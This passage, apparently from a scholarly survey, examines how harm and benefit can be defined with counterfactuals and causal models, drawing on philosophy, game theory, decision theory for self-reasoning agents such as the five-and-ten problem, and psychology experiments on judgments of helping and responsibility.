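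These results show that the penalty changes which drugs the policy selects, and that the loss in average outcome can be moderate. The harm rates are less certain. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations, but they report results only for 0, 0.5 and 1, and negative correlations would imply more harm. They also report the same harm rate, 26.8%, at all three values for the policy that ignores harm, although by their formula it should vary with the correlation ρ.

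### What an agent's behavior reveals about its beliefs

The same gap appears when an observer tries to work out how much harm an agent expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI agent that chooses actions using an internal causal model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model.

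Many models fit the same behavior, and they can imply different amounts of harm from a decision compared with a default. Bellot and colleagues conclude that behavior determines the agent's expected harm only within limits, but their printed formula for those limits is wrong for harm as they define it. If 80% of patients recover under the agent's decision and 50% under the default, the formula gives a range of 30% to 50%, although at most 20% of patients can be worse off. That range bounds the share who would recover either way. The correct limits are 0 to 20%, the same as those derived from a trial. An agent that treats every patient may therefore believe that the treatment kills nobody or that it kills a fifth of them, and it will act the same way in either case if it simply maximizes expected recovery.

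## Alternatives that are not well defined

Data rarely show how a patient would have fared with a different treatment, but the question is at least well defined. In other cases the question itself is unclear, because "if the agent had acted otherwise" does not specify a single course of events.

### Different ways of doing nothing

Suppose that if Ann had not watered the plant, she would either have stayed in bed or gone for a walk. Ben waters the plant only if he sees her go for a walk. The plant would therefore have died if she had stayed in bed and lived if she had gone for a walk, so it is not obvious whether the plant would have lived if she had not watered it.

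Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis analyzed statements of the form "If A had been true, B would have been true" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Such a statement is true if B is true in the closest worlds where A is true, meaning the ones most like the actual world. Suppose the world where Ann stays in bed and the world where she goes for a walk are equally close, and the plant lives in only one of them. Lewis requires B to be true in all the closest worlds, so "the plant would have died" and "the plant would have lived" are both false. Stalnaker assumes a single closest world, so one of the two statements is true, but nothing in the story determines which.

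In a causal model, Ann's action can have three values, and an intervention has to set it to one of them. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, notes that causal models have no obvious way to interpret "if she had stayed in bed or gone for a walk". Under the conditions Beckers and colleagues use to state the counterfactual account, one worse alternative is enough for a benefit, so Ann benefited Cora by 1. On Lewis's analysis, Ann did not benefit Cora, because it is not true that Cora would have been worse off.

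If the action variable can only be 1 or 0, the modeler has already decided what Ann would have done instead of watering. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns against using the same notation for an operation in a model and an action in the world. Setting a variable to 0 is a single operation in the model, but a person who doesn't water could be doing many different things.

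The two approaches can also change different facts. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to every infected patient and nobody else. An infected patient has a utility of 0.6 with the drug and 0 without it, and an uninfected patient has a utility of 1. One infected patient gets the drug. An intervention that withholds the drug leaves him infected, so his utility falls to 0, and the drug benefited him by 0.6. But someone could argue that in the closest world where he gets no drug, the doctor follows her usual practice and he never caught the infection. On that view, his utility without the drug is 1, so the drug harmed him by 0.4.

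Lewis would reject the second answer because it backtracks. He would allow a small miracle that stops the doctor from prescribing, which gives the same result as the intervention. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) defines small miracles precisely. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws fixed and lets only the initial conditions change. The phrase "closest world" is ambiguous between these readings until someone specifies what makes worlds close.

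Halpern proved that the two frameworks can be made to agree exactly if the equations are not circular and the statements do not begin with "if A or B". With circular equations, they can conflict even when every intervention has a unique result. Suppose nobody came to a party, and the three people on the guest list follow these rules:

- Ben comes exactly when Ann comes and Dan does not.
- Dan comes exactly when Ben comes and Ann does not.
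- Ann comes exactly when Dan comes and Ben does not.

An intervention that brings Ann also brings Ben, but not Dan. Likewise, bringing Ben brings only Dan, and bringing Dan brings only Ann. For a ranking of worlds by closeness to match these interventions, the closest world with Ann in it must be the one with Ann and Ben, so that world must be closer than the one with Dan and Ann. By the same reasoning, the world with Ben and Dan must be closer than the one with Ann and Ben, and the world with Dan and Ann must be closer than the one with Ben and Dan. These requirements are circular, so no ranking can satisfy all three.

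### Choices that could have gone either way

Even if it is certain that Ann would have stayed in bed, there may be no fact about what Ben would have done. In the earlier version, Ben either was at home or was not, and the 90% chance that he was at home reflected only Ann's incomplete knowledge. Suppose instead that he was at home and would have decided on the spot, with a 90% chance of watering the plant. Because Ann watered it, he never had to decide. His character and the laws of nature are compatible with either choice, and nothing he did later shows which he would have made. It is hard to see what could make it true that he would have watered the plant, or that he would not have.

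A causal model avoids the problem by assigning a value to a background variable for Ben's decision. This treats the decision like a coin that has a result although nobody tossed it. If the argument is right, there is no such value, so there is no fact about whether Ann's watering made Cora better off.

One reply is that the probability is enough, because it still gives Ann's watering an expected benefit of 0.1, as in the earlier version. A related reply keeps ordinary statements about what would have happened but lets them be true under weaker conditions. In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb 2012), "if A, then B" can be true even if B is false in some relevant possibilities where A is true, as long as these exceptions are not too widespread.

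Using a probability cutoff to decide what would have happened can lead to contradictions. Suppose the cutoff is 95%, and ten neighbors each have an independent 99% chance of saving a different plant. By this rule, each plant would have lived, but it is false that all ten would have, because the probability of that is only about 90%. Stating the probabilities themselves avoids this problem.

But probabilities can be enough to decide whether to act without determining whether the act did harm. Suppose Ben has a 50% chance of watering the plant by himself and a 60% chance if Ann asks him. Ann should therefore ask. She does, but he refuses and the plant dies. If we compare the chances beforehand, her request benefited Cora by 0.1. If we compare the actual outcome with the chance Cora would have had without the request, it harmed her by 0.5. If there were a fact about what Ben would have done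 without being asked, the request would have either harmed her by 1 or had no effect.

### Responses that never had to happen

In a game, the effect of a move depends on how the other players would have responded to a different move. Suppose Ann decides first whether to water the plant. If she does not, Ben decides whether to water it. Each of them gains 2 if the plant lives, and whoever waters it loses 1.

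| Course of play | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann waters | 1 | 2 | lives |
| Ann does not, and Ben waters | 2 | 1 | lives |
| Neither waters | 0 | 0 | dies |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own plan. This game has two equilibria. In one, Ann leaves the plant to Ben, and he waters it. In the other, Ben plans not to water the plant, so Ann waters it. Her payoff is 1, and it would be 0 if she left the plant to Ben and he kept to his plan. Ben has no reason to change his plan because he never has to carry it out.

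Suppose we see Ann water the plant. If Ben would have kept to his plan not to water it, the plant would have died without her, and she benefited Cora by 1. But if Ben had faced the choice, watering would have given him 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call such a threat not credible. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains Reinhard Selten's remedy, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the plans must form an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If Ben would have acted as Selten's condition requires, he would have watered the plant, and Ann's benefit to Cora is 0, even though the actual events are the same in both cases.

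Assuming that the players are rational does not always settle how they would have responded. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, for up to six moves. The first player's payoff comes first in each pair:

| First stop | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Move 1 | 1, 0 |
| Move 2 | 0, 2 |
| Move 3 | 3, 1 |
| Move 4 | 2, 4 |
| Move 5 | 5, 3 |
| Move 6 | 4, 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6, 5 |

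At move 6, the second player does better by stopping. Knowing this, the first player should stop at move 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so she should stop at move 1. The second player then gets 0. If he would have stopped at move 2, the first player's decision left him worse off by 2. But if she had continued, she would have done something he thought a rational player would never do. He might then have expected her to continue again, and continued himself. In that case, her decision to stop left him worse off by anything from 1 to 6.

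Robert Aumann proved that players reach the result of this backward reasoning if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Stalnaker constructed a model in which rationality is common knowledge but the players do not reach that result. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, traced the disagreement to how each interprets the statement that if a player were to reach a certain point, he would be rational there. Aumann judges the player's plan by what the player knows in the actual situation. Stalnaker judges it by what the player would know in the nearest situation where play does reach that point, and by then the player may have changed his mind about the other player.

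### When others predict or copy the agent

So far, the others have responded to what the agent does. They can also act on a prediction of it. Suppose Ben has to leave for the day before Ann gets up. He knows that she reliably waters plants, so he does nothing. Let R = 1 if Ann is the kind of person who waters, and P = 1 if Ben predicts that she will:

- P = R
- A = R
- B = not P
- L = A or B

In the actual case R = 1, so Ben correctly predicts that Ann will water the plant and goes away. Ann waters it, and it lives. If we set A to 0, Ben has still gone away, so B stays at 0 and the plant dies. Ann's act therefore benefited Cora by 1. If we set R to 0 instead, Ben foresees that Ann will not water the plant and does it himself, so the plant lives. Ann's reliability therefore had no effect on Cora.

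*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a separate variable for an agent's decision rule, like R here, to compare theories of rational choice. Its main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. With the contents fixed, taking one box instead of two costs the agent $1,000. But an agent whose rule is to take only the opaque box can expect $990,000, which is $979,000 more than the $11,000 an agent can expect if its rule is to take both.

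The alternative to cooperating is ambiguous in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents run the same deterministic program, cannot communicate, and both cooperate. If we change only one agent's act to defection, she gets 3 and her copy gets 0, so her cooperation made the copy better off by 2 and her worse off by 1. If we instead change the program they both run so that it defects, each gets 1, so cooperating made each of them better off by 1.

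Changing one agent's decision rule does not give the second result, because the copy's rule is in a different machine. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's own rule. To change both copies, we have to intervene on the program wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention rather than a physical one.

| What we change | Effect on the agent of taking one box | Effect on the agent of cooperating | Effect on the copy of the agent's cooperating |
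|---|---|---|---|
| The act | −$1,000 | −1 | +2 |
| This agent's decision rule | +$979,000 | −1 | +2 |
| The program in every copy | +$979,000 | +1 | +1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so it recommends taking both boxes and defecting. Its defenders say that the agent cannot affect the contents of the box or the copy's choice. Soares and Fallenstein object that one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects, so the causal comparison uses an impossible case. But any counterfactual about a deterministic agent involves something that could not have happened given its program and situation. What to hold fixed depends on the question. We should change only one machine to find out what a fault in it would have done, but every copy to find out what a programmer did by writing the program.

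Whether an act benefits or harms an agent can also depend on whether the alternative changes only that act or the agent's rule for choosing acts. In another example, a blackmailer can release a virus that would cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He can predict the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million. But if the agent had a rule of never paying, the blackmailer would not have released the virus, so the rule of paying costs the agent $100 million.

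Sometimes the set-up is impossible. If Ben tells Ann his prediction and she always does the opposite, he cannot predict correctly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor foresee how the agent would respond to a particular observation. For example, Ben can correctly predict that if he tells Ann she will water the plant, she will not.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can reason about its own program may find it hard to say what would happen if it acted differently. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever amount it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

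This looks safe, but if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent can find.
2. The agent then finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In the logic of these proofs, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
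5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can prove this by examining its own program.
6. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is a proof of P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Step 5 meets the theorem's condition, so the supposition in step 1 is correct. The problem remains for a real agent, which has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for limited searches, in which a short enough proof exists once the limit is above some threshold.

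The agent's statement that it gets nothing if it takes the $10 is true, but only because it does not take the $10. Someone outside can replace its program with one that takes the $10 and see that it gets $10. By that comparison, taking the $5 cost the agent $5, although the statement it proved implies that taking the $10 would have cost it $5.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate, both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate. The reasoning here is about what both programs actually do, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the agent uses it to evaluate an action it will not take.

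Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent that looks for short proofs first takes the $10 in this simple case, but if the rules are harder to work out, the misleading proof may be the shortest. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs ends up dividing by zero, because it gives a probability of 0 to any action it knows it will not take. Adding a little uncertainty avoids that, but the agent may then expect to take the $10 only if its hardware has failed, and so associate the action with the other consequences of a failure.

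Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the results. But the results of a random act can differ from those of a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a job applicant whose interviewer can read her program. The interviewer might not hold a random theft against her because he could not foresee it, but he would not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

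### Logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual says what would have happened if a program had given an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Lewis's analysis does not help here, because if there is no possible world where the agent takes the $10, then every claim about what would happen if it did is true, including both that it would get $10 and that it would get nothing.

One group of proposals prevents the misleading proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent can be ready to defy any proof that it will take a given action. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic of knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Either method may stop the agent from taking the $5 because of such a proof, but neither defines what makes a counterfactual about an untaken action true.

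Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some action leads to each, and takes the first action for which it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an action that leads to getting $10. If it could prove that it would not take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $5 leads to getting $10, and it might then take the $5, contradicting the first proof. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, it never proves that it would not take the $5, and it takes the $10.

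The method works for an agent's own choice but fails when used to evaluate another program. Suppose a program always chooses Low, which gives the affected person 1, while Medium would give her 2 and High would give her 3. The correct harm, compared with Medium, is 1. But it is easy to prove that the program never chooses Medium, so one can also prove that if it did, she would get 3, which makes the harm 2, or that she would get 1, which makes the harm 0. This is a serious limitation because a definition of harm usually has to apply to somebody else's action.

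Other proposals extend causal models by adding a variable for the output of a program. Intervening on this variable changes the output of every copy of the program, as in the bottom row of the table for Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) bases its recommendations on these counterfactuals, but acknowledges that it has no satisfying account of how to work them out in practice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone would have to recognize the same program written in another language, and decide how the change affects programs that only resemble it.

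These details can change what an agent should do. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If changing the agent's program changes the opponent's act accordingly, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better only if the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. But when two programs are only similar, there is no agreed way to determine how much one would change if the other did. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody knows how to learn the results of logical interventions from observation or experiment, even in principle. Bunthut (2020), in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes a graph whose variables are statements connected by inferences, but says the method is not workable in its current form.

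Philosophers have also tried to make sense of impossible suppositions. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's analysis and rank them by similarity. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, prefers to treat such a supposition as a change in what the words mean, so that one asks what would follow if they were interpreted differently. This lets one reason about the supposition without contradiction, but Kocurek acknowledges that it leaves open which interpretations are reasonable.

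Kocurek also argues that the problem arises less often than it seems. A particular program could not have given a different output, but the agent could have run a different program. If "the agent's program" means whichever program it happens to run, then "if the agent's program had chosen the $10" describes an ordinary possibility. The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain which program it runs, as an artificial agent with access to its own code might be.

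Someone judging the action from outside can often define the alternative by supposing that the machine had run a different program. If it had run a program that takes the $10, it would have received $10. With two copies of the machine, she also has to decide whether only one of them would have run the different program. Changing the program changes both copies if they load it from a single file, but only one if an engineer installed it separately on each.

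## How far worked examples can test a definition

Philosophers and computer scientists test nearly all of these definitions by telling a short story, modeling it, working out what the definition implies, and comparing the result with what they think most people would say. This method has exposed mistakes. For example, a story about a loaded but unfired gun led Halpern and Pearl to revise their first definition of causation.

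A definition can use only what is in the model, but people who hear the story behind a worked example may respond to something the equations leave out. The modeler can also often change the result by choosing different variables. And there are far more possible models than stories.

### Two stories with the same equations

In a story by Christopher Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots a victim. His supervisor was ready to shoot if the trainee lost his nerve. Let T = 1 if the trainee shoots, R = 1 if the supervisor is ready to step in, S = 1 if the supervisor shoots, and D = 1 if the victim dies:

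- S = R and not T
- D = T or S

*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) continues the story in a hospital. The victim is barely alive when a trainee surgeon operates and saves him. Her supervisor was ready to operate if she lost her nerve. The equations are the same, with operating in place of shooting and survival in place of death. Most people would probably say that each trainee caused the result, so a definition can safely treat these two stories alike.

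In other pairs, people want different verdicts. Keeping the golf clubs and withholding a customary tip have the same equations, and Beckers and colleagues separate them by the default utility. A default does not always help, though. In an example from Ned Hall, a train is approaching a switch, and an engineer flips it, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when and how it would have arrived anyway. Let F = 1 if she flips the switch, and let RT, LT and E be 1 if the train takes the right track, takes the left track, and arrives:

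- RT = F
- LT = not F
- E = RT or LT

Since RT always equals F, these equations have the same form as the plant equations, with the engineer in Ann's place and the left track in Ben's. Most philosophers say flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive. Under Halpern's definition it did, because if we hold LT at 0 and set F to 0, the train takes neither track and never arrives.

Suppose a man is lying unconscious on the line beyond the point where the tracks rejoin, and the train kills him. With these equations, the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies that the engineer strictly harmed him, although he would have died whichever track the train took. Changing the default does not avoid this result, since the man could surely expect to stay alive. As with the bodyguard's antidote, anyone who credits Ann but clears the engineer needs a reason from outside the equations. One such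 reason is that a train must take one of the tracks, while a neighbor might well fail to water a plant.

### An account that changed its verdicts

Between 2020 and 2025, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven definitions of actual causation. Andreas and Günther relied heavily on the contrast between preemption, as in the assassin story, and switches, as in the train story. They assumed that each example has one correct verdict, the one people find intuitive, and that a definition fails if it gets any example wrong.

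Their latest definition begins with a model in which it is still open whether the cause and the effect occurred. To test whether C caused E:

1. Delete facts from the description of what happened until the equations and the remaining facts no longer settle whether C or E occurred. Keep as many facts as possible.
2. Suppose that C occurred, and check whether E follows.
3. Check the deleted facts. Any that are neither upstream nor downstream of C must be deviant, meaning less normal than their opposites. A fact is deviant if, for example, it violates a moral norm.

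One may also delete equations, but not those for anything that depends on C.

In the assassin story, we keep the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. If we also kept his readiness to shoot, it would follow that the trainee shot, so we have to delete the supervisor's readiness. The rule allows this deletion because readiness to commit murder violates a norm. If we then suppose that the trainee shot, the death follows, so the shot counts as a cause.

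In the train story, deleting a fact never leaves open both whether the engineer flipped the switch and whether the train arrives. If we keep the fact that the train did not take the left track, it follows that the engineer flipped the switch. If we delete that fact, it still follows that the train arrives, since it must take one track or the other. Flipping the switch is therefore not a cause.

So far the definition gives the verdicts that Andreas and Günther wanted. In the hospital case, however, the norms of medicine require the supervisor to be ready to operate. Under the rule, that readiness therefore cannot be deleted, and the definition implies that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. Beckers thinks that few people would accept this. Ann's credit is also uncertain. If the model has a variable for whether Ben is at home and ready to help, its equations match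 those of the assassin case, and Ann counts as having saved the plant only if Ben's readiness is deviant. Andreas and Günther usually treat an event as more deviant than its absence, which would give Ann the credit, but she would not get it if good neighbors are expected to keep an eye on each other's plants.

In several earlier papers, they distinguished preemption from switches using only the equations, and criticized rival definitions for not doing so. In 2022 they also criticized Halpern for appealing to normality, and showed that their definition at the time gave the same verdict on three different models of the train story without it. By 2024 they needed the rule about deviance to get that verdict on two of the three models.

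Beckers argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. If the equations alone distinguish the examples, their later definitions are wrong about some models of the switch. If deviance distinguishes them, the later definitions are wrong about preemption whenever the backup is normal, and their main criticism of their rivals fails. He concludes that intuitions cannot serve as fixed data when their defenders have revised them.

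The revisions make it hard to claim that the verdicts were obvious. They don't prove that the latest definition is wrong, because people can have good reasons for changing their minds. Beckers's argument compares Andreas and Günther's later verdicts with their earlier ones, so it doesn't depend on his own intuition about the surgeon.

Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as a new kind of account, neither regularity nor counterfactual. On a regularity account, whether C causes E depends on whether C belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, is enough for E. A counterfactual account builds on the but-for test. Beckers also proves that the latest definition is equivalent to a regularity definition that Andreas and Günther published in 2024, and to a version that supposes C did not occur. No example could have revealed this equivalence. The three definitions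 agree about every case in every model, so no example can favor one over another. One could still prefer one of them because it explains better why C caused E, but Beckers replies that Andreas and Günther have not said what that advantage would be.

### Adding a variable or an option

The verdict on the engineer depends on having separate variables for the two tracks, although a model with a single variable describes the same railway. Suppose one variable records which track the train takes, with the values "left" and "right", and the train arrives either way. There is then no contingency in which the train takes neither track, and nothing can be held fixed that would stop it from arriving. In this model, the engineer did not cause the man's death and did not harm him.

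Adding variables to a model can even switch the verdict of Halpern's definition between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, although each new model preserves all the relations in the one before it. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, the verdict can change from "cause" to "not a cause", but adding more variables cannot change it back. Stability therefore also requires assumptions that the equations do not contain.

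Adding an option has a similar effect in Shiffrin's case of Veronica, who breaks Betty's arm while rescuing her from a river. Let P = 0 if Veronica leaves Betty in the water and P = 1 if she pulls Betty out, breaking her arm. Suppose Betty's utility is 0 if she drowns, 0.8 if she survives with a broken arm, and 1 if she survives unhurt.

With only these two options, the alternative is drowning, which is worse than what happened, so H2 fails and Veronica did not harm Betty under any default. Now add P = 2, for a rescue that leaves the arm intact. That would have been better for Betty by 0.2, so H2 holds, and the verdict depends on the default. If it is being safe and unhurt, Veronica harmed her. If it is drowning, she did not. Beckers and colleagues find the second default quite defensible, because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty at the time. Their measures of harm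 and benefit give:

| Veronica's options | Default: drowning (0) | Default: safe and unhurt (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her, or pull her out as she did | benefit of 0.8 | neither |
| Also, pull her out without breaking her arm | benefit of 0.8 | harm of 0.2 |

The same facts therefore count as a large benefit, a small harm or neither. Whether to include the third option depends partly on what Veronica could actually have done in a fast river. Klocksiem thought such a rescue seemed possible, but others might disagree.

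A hospital could face a similar dispute. Suppose a computer system that reads brain scans overlooks an operable tumor, and the patient dies. A human would probably have found the tumor, so the family says the patient suffered harm. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, and that one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system. Applying the definition to a model limited to those outcomes will not persuade the family, because they reject that limit.

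It is also unclear whether people's intuitions about the rescue are about harm or about compensation. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, Feinberg held that the broken arm was not genuinely harmful, because the benefit of the rescue outweighed it. Shiffrin holds that it was a harm, but that one may generally cause a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. Both can accept that Betty should not demand compensation, so if that is the judgment people feel sure about, it supports neither definition over the other.

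Shiffrin illustrates the difference with a second story, in which a rich man can give his money away only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man named Unlucky, who would not otherwise have received the gold. Shiffrin thinks that Unlucky may claim damages even if he is better off overall, since the brick did not save him from anything worse. But as the lecture notes point out, dropping gold bricks on people could kill them, and that would be wrong even if nobody got hurt. People who side with Unlucky may be reacting to the danger rather than to the harm, and the case is less clear without the danger.

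### More models than stories

Clark Glymour and colleagues, in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), object that the whole debate relies on generalizing from intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases. A rough count supports them. If each variable can be 0 or 1 and can depend only on those before it in a fixed order, then with three variables, as in the plant example, there are 4 possible equations for the second variable and 16 for the third. The first variable can have either value, so there are 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 cases. With four variables there are 32,768, and with five, as in the model of Batman's heart attack, about 2.1 billion.

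Many of these cases differ only in the variables' names or in which value we call 1. If we count each set of such duplicates once, at least half a million cases with five variables remain. The literature on causation has perhaps a few hundred stories, and many of them share a model.

A few worked examples may be good evidence for a definition, just as scientists test general laws on a small number of observations. Philosophers choose their examples because they are hard, and a simple definition that handles the hard cases may well handle the rest. But large models have led to unexpected results that were not apparent from small ones. For example, a model of an election with 19 voters was needed to show that Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions can count the loser's supporters as causes of the winner's victory.

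A computer could search for the smallest models in which two definitions disagree, and someone could then write a story for each. This would at least make the choice of examples less haphazard. Larger models are less useful as tests, however, because few people would have a firm opinion about a case with ten interlocking causes, which leaves no clear intuition to compare with a definition's result.

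### How people judge helping and hindering

Glymour and colleagues also doubted that philosophers' judgments about such cases have any special authority, and noted that psychologists had done little to find out what other people think. Psychologists have since gathered more evidence. Gerstenberg explains many causal judgments by counterfactual simulation. When people decide whether one ball caused another to go through a goal, they imagine how the second ball would have moved if the first had not been there. The surer they are that the second ball would have missed, the more they agree that the first ball was the cause.

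Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg extended this to animations of two players on a grid in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. The red player tries to reach a star before time runs out. The blue player wants to help or hinder red, and only blue can move boxes. To estimate blue's effect, their model simulates red's journey many times without blue, with some random variation. The estimate is the share of runs in which the outcome differs from what actually happened, so it is a probability, whereas conditions C1 to C3 give a yes or no. The model also infers blue's intention by working out which aim would make blue's moves sensible.

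In the first experiment, 200 people in four groups of 50 watched 30 animations. One group judged what blue intended, one judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, one judged how much effort blue made, and one judged how responsible blue was for red's success or failure. The second experiment left out the question about effort, and 150 people in three groups watched 24 animations in which the players reason about each other. In one animation, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way and then leaves it there, so red has to turn back and runs out of time.

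Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the responsibility ratings from the other groups' average answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Ratings of responsibility predicted from | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| The outcome and the number of moves | 0.65 | 0.50 |

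Answers about what would have happened improve predictions of responsibility in both experiments, though in the first, intention alone does almost as well. No fixed mixture of intention and effect fits both sets of animations. On scales from 0 to 100, ten extra points for intention went with about seven extra points of responsibility in the first experiment and four in the second. Ten extra points for the counterfactual went with about 2.5 and 5.5.

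Participants rated how responsible blue was, not whether blue had actually helped or hindered red, so these results do not show that the definition of harm should include the agent's intention. Wu and colleagues distinguish helping from meaning to help, with the example of a child who wants to help with the shopping but slows her parent down. The data are consistent with the view, assumed by most of the formal definitions, that harm and benefit depend on counterfactuals and that responsibility also depends on intention. However, they do not test the claim about harm and benefit.

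A third experiment shows that ratings of responsibility can change while the effect stays the same. One group of 50 people saw a single round, in which red failed. Another 50 saw the same round after an earlier one between the same players, from which red could have learned whether blue was a helper or a hinderer. Red's average responsibility rating for the failure was 44 in the group that saw one round and 73 in the group that saw both. Blue's fell from 60 to 50, although blue made the same moves. A definition of harm that tracked these ratings would therefore be tracking something other than blue's effect on red.

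The experiments also don't test the main dispute about preemption, because they have only two players and so no second helper standing by, as Ben does. In a more relevant study, *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg found that people's judgments of responsibility depend on how easily someone else could have taken the person's place. This suggests that Ben's readiness to step in would affect how people judge Ann, whereas under Halpern's definition her watering is a cause however reliable Ben is. Again, people's judgments of responsibility could vary in this way while their judgments of causation stayed the same.

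On suggestions, *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to group members who could influence others, especially if they knew they could. These judgments conflict with a strict reading of Hart and Honoré's rule, under which another person's choice completely breaks the link between an act and its result. Knowing about an influence does not make it stronger, so the effect of knowledge is again what one would expect of judgments about responsibility.

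Experiments could test definitions more directly by asking people whether an action made someone better or worse off, using pairs of stories chosen because two definitions disagree about them. A count of the answers would replace an author's guess about what most people would say. Researchers would still have to decide how to use those answers. Wu and colleagues note that people often find it easier to imagine alternatives to abnormal events than to normal ones, so expectations about how someone should have acted can change their judgments. Halpern, like Andreas and Günther, builds normality into the definition of causation. But Bradley suspected that moral disapproval distorts judgments of harm, which would be a reason to leave norms out of the definition. An experiment can measure how strongly norms affect people's answers, but it can't establish whether that influence is part of the concept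 or a mistake in applying it.

People may not share a single concept. In the second experiment, the combination of intention and counterfactual best explained the average ratings, but it best explained the ratings of only 14 of the 50 participants. Intention alone or the counterfactual alone did better for the other 36.
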